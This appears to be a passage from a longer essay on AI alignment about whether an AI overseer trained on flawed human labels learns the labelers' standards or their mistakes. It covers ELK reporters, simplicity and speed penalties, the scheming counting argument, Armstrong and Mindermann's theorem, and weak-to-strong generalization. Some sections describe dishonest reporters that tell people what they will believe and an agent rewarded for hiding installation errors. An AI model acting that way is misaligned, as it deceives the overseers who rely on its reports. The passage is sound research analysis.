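Ordinary labels such as A's refute only the rule about polish, and even that rule can survive for a while if it is short enough. Suppose it is 20 bits shorter than "accept if sound" but gets 10% of the labels wrong. Encoding its errors adds about 0.47 bits per label to its total, so its total stays lower until the developer has collected 43 labels. To refute the second and fourth rules, the developer needs cases like C and D, where somebody knows the answer by means the labelers didn't have. A single mistake like B counts against the faithful rule.

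If the developer has only clean labels on checkable answers, the first, second and fourth rules all fit the data, so the choice among them depends on description length. The second and fourth are almost the same rule. Both must specify what the three labelers can detect, and they differ in what to do when the labelers can't tell. That default takes about one bit to specify, but it determines whether the overseer accepts every flaw the labelers can't detect or rejects every sound answer they can't verify. A preference for short rules therefore gives almost no indication of which of the two a model would learn.

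Whether the faithful rule is shorter than the strict or lenient one depends on what the model already represents. To use invented figures, a model with a clear internal signal for whether evidence supports a conclusion might need ten more bits to express "accept if sound" and several hundred to describe what a busy physician overlooks. The figures could be reversed for a model trained mostly on product reviews and ratings, which represents readers' reactions well and evidence badly. If a model has a good signal for unfamiliar text, "reject the unfamiliar" might be the shortest rule of all. A large language model probably has all of these signals to some degree, in which case the rules might differ by only a few bits. Simplicity therefore doesn't favor the same rule in every model, and finding out which rule it favors in a given model would require examining that model's internals.

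### Skipping checks and rejecting by default

Christiano and colleagues next consider penalizing computation. A human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas a translator seems able to look the answer up. The earlier objection applies at first, because if the predictor's net has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, even a trivial operation on each makes the lookup slow.

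A translator has an advantage in speed, though not in length, because it can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what happened. The simulator has to do its own inference in the human model, which takes longer as cases get harder. So the translator's advantage might grow as systems become more capable.

This helps only if the training cases are neither too easy nor too hard. If the human model can handle them easily, the simulator's compute stays fixed while the predictor grows, and translation eventually becomes the slower method. Cases that are too hard don't help either. For example, an encrypted message that neither reporter can read gives neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones and can't rule out a dataset on which translation is reliably faster.

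"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. This assumes that the predictor works through events in order. A translator asked whether the diamond is in the room can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief took it. A simulator must wait until the predictor reaches the end of the footage, because what the human believes may depend on a late clue, such as a rip in the fake screen the thief left behind.

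The problem is a reporter that stops early, answering "safe" once it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe so. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the point of rigging, what the human will believe is already settled, but nobody can yet say whether the theft will happen. The reporter can therefore answer "safe" without doing the rest of the computation. On training cases where people are never fooled, its answers are correct and it is sometimes faster than the translator, so the penalty favors it. The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in contest entries that penalized reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations, because establishing what a person will believe may take fewer activations than establishing what is true.

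The robber's case favors leniency because the fast conclusion happens to be "safe". A reporter could equally well stop once it had predicted people would believe the diamond was gone, and it would then raise false alarms.

In the medical example, a time limit can lead to either a strict or a lenient overseer. Suppose every answer in the training data has at most eight steps to check, and the model learns to check eight. The new answers have 20 steps, and each flawed answer has one flaw, equally likely to be in any step. Of 100 such answers, 60 are good and 40 are flawed, and checking eight steps catches 16 of the flawed ones. A lenient model approves any answer in which it has found no flaw, so it wrongly accepts the other 24. A strict model rejects any answer it hasn't finished checking, so it wrongly rejects all 60 good ones. Both policies take the same time and fit all the training labels.

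Christiano and colleagues find speed penalties more promising if training also compares a reporter's answers across many cases and penalizes patterns that make no sense. In their example, the vault stops a robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it rigs its own camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. An innocuous-looking feature of the actions raises the chance of rigging to 49%, for reasons people don't understand. When that feature is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. To a human simulator, successful defense and rigging are equally good explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both together in only 0.5%, although independent events would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports 49% rigging and 1% successful defense, with the overlap that independence predicts.

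A dishonest reporter could learn to remove the odd correlation. To do so, it would have to find where the human model goes wrong, and the obvious method, running the huge predictor several times, is slow. But a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough to find the same errors, and would need very little computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues consider their own counterargument far from conclusive.

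### Whether training rewards speed at all

These arguments matter for real systems only if training penalizes computation. Christiano and colleagues note that their penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it spends on a question. The parameters don't control this in a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Every word passes through the same number of layers whatever rule the network has learned, so a rule that needs a third of the layers runs no faster than one that needs them all. The network can't make a judgment in a single pass if it takes more successive steps than there are layers, but a judgment that fits within that limit has no advantage for being quick.

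The situation changes when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its reasoning can then run to 50 words or 50,000, and developers who pay for every word may cap the length or reduce the reward as the length grows. Either measure acts as a speed penalty, which favors dropping checks that seldom change the verdict in training. For example, suppose the extra length of a check reduces the reward by 0.01, a wrong verdict reduces it by 1, and the check exposes a flaw in one answer out of 500. The check then prevents an average loss of 0.002, which is less than the 0.01 reduction for its length, so training tends to remove it.

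If the model skips the check, its verdict depends on how common the flaw was in training. Since 499 of the 500 answers would have passed, approving without checking is almost always right, and the overseer becomes lenient about that flaw. If most answers had failed, it would learn to reject by default. A developer whose training data consist mainly of good answers should therefore expect a length penalty to favor leniency. This follows from how the reward is calculated, but no experiment described here has measured it on a trained judge. Reward can also bias a model in ways unrelated to length, as in the case of OpenAI's o3, discussed below.

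### The evidence that networks prefer simple functions

There is much better evidence for a simplicity bias than for a speed bias. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues asked whether this bias explains why networks generalize.

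One experiment used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. A function counted as more complex the less a standard compression method could shorten its list. The experiment sampled 100 million random settings of a network's parameters and recorded which function each one produced. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

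Then they trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any given set of 64 training outputs, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. To check that simplicity bias was the cause, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The networks then generalized much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. So to generalize well, a network needs a simplicity bias strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

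All the networks did poorly when the target was complex, and the function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. So if the faithful overseer is a complicated function of the text, a network may well learn a simpler function that agrees with it on the labeled answers.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) provides similar evidence for larger architectures. It reports that transformers typically learn patterns that involve few inputs at a time before patterns that involve many. A text's polish probably involves few, since a reader can often detect it a phrase at a time, while whether a conclusion follows from a set of data involves many.

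None of this settles which overseer a large model would learn. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity on a list of outputs, starting from untrained networks. A developer who trains a judge usually starts from a model that already has millions of learned features, and a rule that looks complicated as a list of outputs may be a small adjustment to one of them. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs, points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Every predictor therefore has a simplicity bias in some language. Saying that a model is biased toward simple overseers is informative only if the language is specified, and for a large model that language is its internal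 concepts.

### The dispute over counting

The same question arises in a dispute about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument: a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and all of them lead to good behavior in training, so scheming deserves serious weight unless something about training works against it. Evan Hubinger had made a related argument the year before. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize, because most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Hubinger answered that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions, which gives simple functions a larger share.

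Mingard and colleagues' experiment partly supports both sides. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data, as a naive count assumes, did no better than chance, while real networks generalized. That supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions. But Mingard and colleagues explain the result by counting parameter settings, as Hubinger recommends, and that count predicted quite well what training would find.

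Having many versions doesn't give lenient rules an advantage over faithful ones. Lenient rules have many versions because each can make its own exceptions on cases that nobody checked. Suppose the basic lenient rule takes 30 bits, and there are 2^m versions that each take m more bits. Each version has a weight of 2^−(30+m), so together they weigh 2^−30, the same as the basic rule. The versions of the faithful rule add up in the same way. (This does mean that a model that learns some version of the faithful rule will probably have a few odd exceptions.) Which family is favored depends on the difference in length between the two basic rules, or more exactly on the share of parameter settings that produce each family. Nobody has measured that share for a model large enough to judge medical answers.

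### Letting people supply the prior

If a network's own preferences are so hard to predict, a developer might try to replace them with human ones. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, the method in which a search looks for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. The search also takes account of how plausible people find the change to begin with. If z is a proposed set of notes on how to judge the answers, the search looks for the z that maximizes

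log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is the probability people assign to the notes before seeing the labels, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they assign to label y for answer x if they believe the notes. The search needs far more of these judgments than people could make, so models learn to imitate both kinds. People then use the notes the search selects to judge answers they couldn't judge before, and another model learns to predict those judgments. That model no longer has to extrapolate, because its training examples include the kind of answer it will later judge.

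For the medical overseer, the notes might explain how to tell whether an analysis of raw trial data is sound. A rival set of notes might be to accept anything the physician would not fault. Both sets fit the clean labels. If people consider the first set a thousand times more plausible than the second as an account of what makes a medical answer good, the first gains an advantage of about ten bits, regardless of which rule would be shorter to encode in a neural network.

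The method has to put the notes in a form that people can use. Text may be poorly suited to knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. A neural network with a caption on each part could hold more, but the captions may be wrong. A part captioned "the data support the conclusion" might fit the labels just as well if it actually responds to a confident tone, and people would have to study how it works to notice. Christiano and colleagues also worry that the most useful notes could amount to an instruction to run some physics simulation, in which case the developer would again face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

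A human prior can also make an overseer stricter or more lenient. People find some true things implausible, so an overseer built on their prior would tend to reject good answers that rely on those things, unless the data outweighed the prior. For example, many doctors once did not believe that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, and their prior would have given a very low probability to notes that relied on this. The overseer could also be lenient if people found a flawed method of analysis intuitive.

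Christiano and colleagues still hope that better versions of these penalties would force even a dishonest reporter to do some direct translation internally, alongside various shortcuts, though they put the chance of this below one half. People using imitative generalization could then learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate, readable pieces, and keep only the translator. They would still have to decide which of the labelers' verdicts expressed a standard and which were mistakes, and a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows that they cannot decide this through a preference for simplicity.

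## Telling labelers' standards apart from their mistakes

A faithful overseer has the labelers' standards without their mistakes, so a developer who wants one has to work out which verdicts reflect standards and which are mistakes. Suppose the physician in the medical example rejects an accurate answer that bluntly tells a patient that a tumor is incurable. The data would contain the same "reject" under either of two explanations. She may think medical answers should be considerate, in which case a better judge would also reject the answer. Or the tone may have irritated her at the end of a long afternoon, and rejecting the answer was a mistake.

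The gaps in the data discussed so far arose because nobody could label the hard answers. This ambiguity would remain even if the developer knew how the physician would judge every possible answer at every hour of the day. The developer would know that she rejects blunt answers in the afternoon and approves them in the morning, but not which of the two was the mistake.

### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

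Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for human behavior in general. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The reward is a function that scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner is whatever turns that reward into behavior, including the person's reasoning, biases and ignorance. An observer sees only the result:

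planner(reward) = behavior

For a labeler, each situation is an answer to judge, and the possible actions are to approve it or reject it. The reward is her standard, and the planner is the whole process that turns the standard into a verdict, including any failure to notice flaws. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help separate her standard from her mistakes.

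Every possible reward then fits the person's behavior, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behavior makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple rules does not get around this "no free lunch" result, though it usually gets around others like it. Their proof uses some strange accounts of what a person wants. The table shows how these accounts apply to answers A and B from the previous section. The labelers rejected A, which names the wrong drug, and the physician approved B, which misreads a study.

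| Account | What the labelers want | How they reach a verdict | Better judge on A | Better judge on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Sound answers | With care, but missing some flaws | Reject | Reject |
| Infallible | To do exactly what they do | They always get what they want | Reject | Accept |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habit | No preference | No preference |
| Contrary | To do the opposite of what they do | They always pick what they want least | Accept | Reject |
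| Reversed | Unsound answers | As in the intended account, but aiming at the opposite of what they want | Accept | Accept |

All five accounts predict the recorded verdicts perfectly. On the infallible account, the labelers never err, so whatever they approved was right, and any flaw they overlooked counts as acceptable by their standards. An overseer built on this account would be lenient about every flaw the labelers miss, and a better judge would have nothing to correct.

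### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The proof compares description lengths, with K again standing for the length of the shortest program. Take any account that fits the behavior. Running its planner on its reward produces the behavior, so a program for the account becomes a program for the behavior with the addition of a short instruction, a bits long:

K(behavior) ≤ K(any fitting account) + a

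In the other direction, a short program can turn the behavior into the infallible account. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If this takes b bits, then:

K(infallible account) ≤ K(behavior) + b

Together, the two lines show that the infallible account is at most a + b bits longer than the shortest account that fits. For example, if the shortest program for the labelers' verdicts takes 50,000 bits and a and b are 100 bits each, no fitting account can be shorter than 49,900 bits, and the infallible account takes at most 50,100. Similar arguments apply to the indifferent and contrary accounts. The reversed account differs from the intended one by only two minus signs, so they are nearly the same length.

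Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended account is longer than the others, though nothing above shows that it is. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to specify the size of each effect. It would also have to settle questions that the behavior leaves open, such as whether the physician's dislike of blunt answers is a standard. People from different cultures answer such questions differently, and a person may change their answer after hearing an argument. Settling 500 such questions at one bit each would add 500 bits to the intended account.

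The conjecture is plausible, but a short program for the verdicts might consist of a standard followed by a description of blind spots, so the intended account could be among the shortest. Even then, the division between standard and blind spot would fall wherever it made the program shortest, which need not be where people would put it.

Description length also depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the intended account is a single character. A pretrained model may slightly resemble such a language, since it already represents much of how people talk about standards and mistakes. Even so, the infallible account stays within a + b bits of the intended one, provided that the model can express the steps in the proof in few bits. If the intended account were ten bits shorter, it would still have odds of about a thousand to one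 over the infallible account. The theorem therefore removes the main reason for expecting a preference for simplicity to pick the right account, but it does not imply that such a preference always picks the wrong one.

Penalizing computation as well doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent account takes about as long to run as the behavior itself. The infallible account could be about as fast if its planner can read the reward's program. The planner could then run the behavior once instead of comparing the rewards for approving and rejecting, which requires working out what the labeler would do for each comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex. This would exclude the simplest strange accounts but allow mixtures, such as one that treats the labelers as indifferent about half the answers and infallible about the rest.

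### Assumptions that favor one account

People judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

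Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. In the usual version, a labeler approves an answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is how much more she values approving it than rejecting it. This excludes the contrary account, but it fails when errors are systematic. If the physician approves nine out of ten answers that misread a study in a certain way, the formula gives v = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which implies, as the infallible account does, that she likes answers with that misreading.

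Another approach is to look at how a person makes decisions as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house that only one possible hand beats. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want his money and have worked out that he probably holds weaker cards. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning hand. Both explanations predict that she calls. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates Bob's chances from the cards or from his manner, but only if its variables represent what their names suggest. With a human labeler, the observer would have to find the corresponding variables in the labeler's brain.

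A language model may learn many normative assumptions from text, because people write corrections, retractions and apologies that record which decisions they regard as mistakes. A developer could ask a model trained on such text whether the physician would stand by her rejection of the blunt answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the developer has assumed that what people call a mistake generally is one.

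That assumption probably works well for familiar errors. It works less well for errors that nobody has noticed, such as the ten unnoticed kinds of flaw in the earlier example, because nobody has written corrections or retractions for the model to learn from. Statements about mistakes are also behavior, produced by people with their own standards and biases, so it can be unclear whether they reflect those people's standards or their mistakes. And where writers disagree about what counts as a mistake, the assumption doesn't determine whose corrections the model should follow.

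### Modeling what labelers see and believe

A more explicit approach is to model the labelers' beliefs. If the physician approved answer B because she believed it reported the study correctly, her approval is evidence that she values correct reporting. A developer who knows what she believed can therefore learn her standard even when her verdict is mistaken.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) applies this idea to evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an AI agent tries to install software and fails. The agent can leave the error message visible or hide it. An evaluator who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

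Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 to the evaluator and a failed installation is worth −5. Seeing no message, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she gives a rating of

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

She rates a visible failure −5. If the developer treats these ratings as the true values, training rewards the agent for hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent accepts a worse actual outcome to make a better impression. They prove that when the evaluator's observations follow deterministically from what happened, training on such ratings can produce suboptimal policies. These policies show one or both of these faults.

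A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can do better. Let u be the value of an untouched system and h the value of a hidden failure. The rating implies that 0.8u + 0.2h = −1. If another rating shows that u = 0, then h = −5, and the incentive to hide errors disappears. Without the second rating, u = −2.5 and h = 5 would also fit, and an agent trained on those values would try to cause hidden failures. Lang and colleagues prove that even when the evaluator's beliefs are known, her feedback determines the values only up to a constant and a set of possible differences that they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is sometimes zero, but it can be large enough to make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad.

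Listing a probability for everything that might have happened is impractical for long tasks. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a vulnerability. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the evaluator likes it and negative if she doesn't:

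- true value = the sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)
- rating = the sum of (strength the evaluator believes it has × its weight)

The ambiguity then comes from changes to the weights that leave every rating the same but alter the true value of something the AI could do. It disappears if scaling and adding the evaluator's beliefs about the examples can produce every combination of features that could occur.

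Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who rates four blocks of code. One is valid but contains a vulnerability that she doesn't notice. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, the weight her standard gives to vulnerabilities doesn't affect her ratings. The developer could set that weight to −5 or +5 and match the feedback perfectly, so the inferred standard might reward vulnerabilities.

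The ambiguity disappears if she also rates a fifth block and notices its vulnerability. Suppose she gives 1 to the block whose vulnerability she missed, because she believes it is simply valid, and −4 to the fifth block, which is valid but visibly vulnerable. The weight on vulnerability must then be −5, so the developer can correct her rating of the block with the missed vulnerability from 1 to −4.

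This is encouraging for overseers, because flaws nobody has noticed may still involve features people care about. If the labelers reject every conclusion they can see the data don't support, the weight they give to unsupported conclusions also applies to a new, subtler statistical error. But if a flaw involves a feature that no labeler has ever believed was present, the labels don't determine its weight, and both strict and lenient overseers fit them.

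The correction also requires knowing that the vulnerability was there. For the hardest medical answers, no labeler can provide that information, so the developer would need a model that represents both what is true of an answer and what a person would believe about it. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a pretrained model to do this. They hope a linear formula can translate the model's internal features into human ones. Their proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it, and it needs something close to ARC's direct translator.

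However, the developer doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features. Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model can, and if its ambiguity is zero. A longer list of possible features is more likely to include the right ones, but broadening the model never reduces its ambiguity, so determining the features' weights may require more feedback.

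Extra assumptions can reduce the ambiguity again. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button, while the evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If every reward is allowed, the ratings would fit a reward that gives +1 for pressing beside the button in one arrangement and −1 for doing so in its mirror image. We can rule out this reward by assuming that the evaluator doesn't care which way up the scene is, but that is another normative assumption that the ratings cannot confirm.

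### When labelers err independently

A developer with several labelers can sometimes estimate how often they are wrong without modeling their beliefs or knowing any right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene introduced a method in 1979 that starts with a guess at the correct answers, estimates each labeler's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose two people judge the same answers, half of which deserve approval. Each is right with probability p, on good and bad answers alike, and an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. They agree when they are both right or both wrong, so

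agreement = p² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to (2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1.

If the two labelers agree 68% of the time, (2p − 1)² = 0.36, so p is either 80% or 20%. The 20% solution corresponds to the reversed account, in which the labelers usually pick the wrong verdict. Choosing 80% requires only the modest normative assumption that people are right more often than not. The calculation also assumes that the two labelers share a standard, so their disagreements are errors and not differences in taste.

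With three labelers, the accuracies can differ. If the first and second agree on 55% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 70%, the same reasoning gives accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%. The developer can then give the third more weight.

Averaging works well in these conditions. If each labeler is 80% accurate, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%. A model that learns the majority verdict is more accurate than any single labeler. This is the clearest case of ordinary labels leading towards a faithful overseer.

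### A blind spot that every labeler shares

Now suppose that on 10% of the answers, every labeler makes the same mistake. On the other 90%, they are still 80% accurate and err independently. Two labelers now agree on 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 100% = 71.2% of the answers. The formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.424, so p is about 83%. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 80% = 72%, so the shared mistakes lower their accuracy from 80% but raise the formula's estimate of it.

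More elaborate agreement statistics can't fix this, because the same pattern could have a harmless cause. If the special 10% were easy answers that everyone judged correctly, the labelers would agree exactly as often.

| | No special answers | 10% in a shared blind spot | 10% that everyone gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two labelers | 68% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 80% | 83% | 83% |
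| True accuracy of each labeler | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| True accuracy of a majority of eleven | 99% | 89% | 99% |

If the blind spot consists of flaws that the labelers can't see, every error it causes is a false acceptance. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are bad and 10 of those have such a flaw. A very large panel would reject the other 40 bad answers and approve all the good ones, but it would also approve those 10. Adding more labelers of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the result without changing those verdicts.

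A labeler who doesn't share the blind spot can appear less accurate than those who do. Suppose a statistician joins the panel and is 80% accurate on every kind of answer. She agrees with each colleague on 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 20% = 63.2% of the answers. The calculation for labelers of differing accuracy then estimates her accuracy at about 70% and still estimates her colleagues' at 83%, although they are only 72% accurate. A developer who weighted the labelers by these estimates would give the most accurate one the least influence. To discover the mistake, the developer would need some answers whose correctness was established by other means.

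### The chess model that outplayed its teachers

Chess offers a test of averaging in which game results provide that outside check. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of human games. The games came from about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then measured each model's rating over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

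At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Temperature controls how a model chooses among the moves it predicts. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near 0, it almost always picks the move with the highest predicted probability, which is effectively a majority vote among the players it learned from.

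Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that exactly imitates the players' mixture of moves can't outperform the best of them. Lowering the temperature can help because different players tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near 0. The gains in the experiment were concentrated in a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

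If 60% of players fell into the same trap, lowering the temperature would make the model worse, because it would play the losing move almost every time instead of 60% of the time. Averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, and a majority vote can make shared errors more consistent.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. In positions common enough to measure, moves were most varied in the 1000 dataset, less varied in the 1300 dataset and least varied in the 1500 dataset. This fits their explanation, but the model might also have been limited by its small size and by not seeing the board.

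The researchers stress that their results provide no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Their chess models removed errors from moves that people already made. An overseer that did the same would recover the verdict labelers would usually give without random slips, which is useful, but it would keep the blind spots they share.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass the people behind its data: skill denoising (the effect in the chess experiment), skill selection and skill generalization. They study all three with simulated experts, each producing data from its own part of a network of facts, and identify several kinds of diversity in the data that help a model outperform its sources. An earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues illustrates how combining specialists can help. If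 each expert is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere, the most common answer is correct in every area, because the guesses are spread across different answers. In the medical example, this could combine a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs with a statistician's knowledge of trials. But each kind of answer needs at least one labeler who can judge it, and the method could fail if the others make the same mistake instead of guessing.

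A diverse group of labelers helps a developer most when its members make mistakes on different answers. A model trained on a single supervisor lacks this variety, and experiments can measure how many of that supervisor's errors it copies.

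## Experiments in which students could copy their supervisor or learn the truth

To count how many of a supervisor's errors a student copies, researchers need a flawed supervisor, a student that could do better, and the correct answers. People who supervise a model that knows more than they do don't have those answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and choosing questions whose answers they already knew.

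They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labeled new examples, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

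For example, in an image-recognition test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network that classified 56.6% of images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. The PGR would be zero if the student only matched AlexNet and 100% if it reached 74.9%.

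### Where students did well and badly

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR after ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
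| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but they recovered least on the third task. That task is the closest to training an overseer, because a developer would use the resulting model to score answers.

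Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the preference task, they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without indicating which ones people preferred, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. None of their methods worked on every task.

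### How many mistakes the students copied

A student can beat its supervisor and still copy most of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The student gives the same answer on 68 of those 70, and on 18 of the 30 that the supervisor got wrong, so it gets 68 + 12 = 80 right. If the ceiling is 90, its PGR is 50%, yet it has copied 60% of the supervisor's mistakes.

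The student in this example agrees with its supervisor on 86 questions. A perfect student would agree only on the 70 that the supervisor got right, so agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy is a sign of copying. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was high on every task and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points to the PGR on that task and 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a rule that reproduces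 labelers' errors wins once there are enough labels.

However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. So the students learned a mixture of the truth and their supervisors' verdicts, and the share of truth grew with student size.

The experiments don't show whether the remaining errors were mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, because Burns and colleagues report accuracy and agreement without separating the two. The distinction doesn't apply to the preference task, where the model chooses between two replies and never rejects both.

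However, their confidence method could influence the direction, because it needs an estimate of the share of answers that deserve each label. Burns and colleagues used one half for the language datasets, which were roughly balanced, and they recommend computing the share from the supervisor's predictions for other datasets. If a lenient supervisor approves 70% of answers when only 50% are good, the method could pass this leniency on to a student that would otherwise have corrected it.

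### Supervisors with mistakes made to order

Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors to test whether the pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of some science questions. The supervisor classifiers could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student improved little on its supervisors and copied many of their errors. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

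They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student roughly recovered the accuracy the supervisor had before the mistakes were added. It removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic errors, much as a majority vote does when labelers share a blind spot.

In another version, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or those that a strong model found hardest, keeping the number of errors the same. Students' accuracy varied widely depending on which labels were flipped. They learned errors based on length much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

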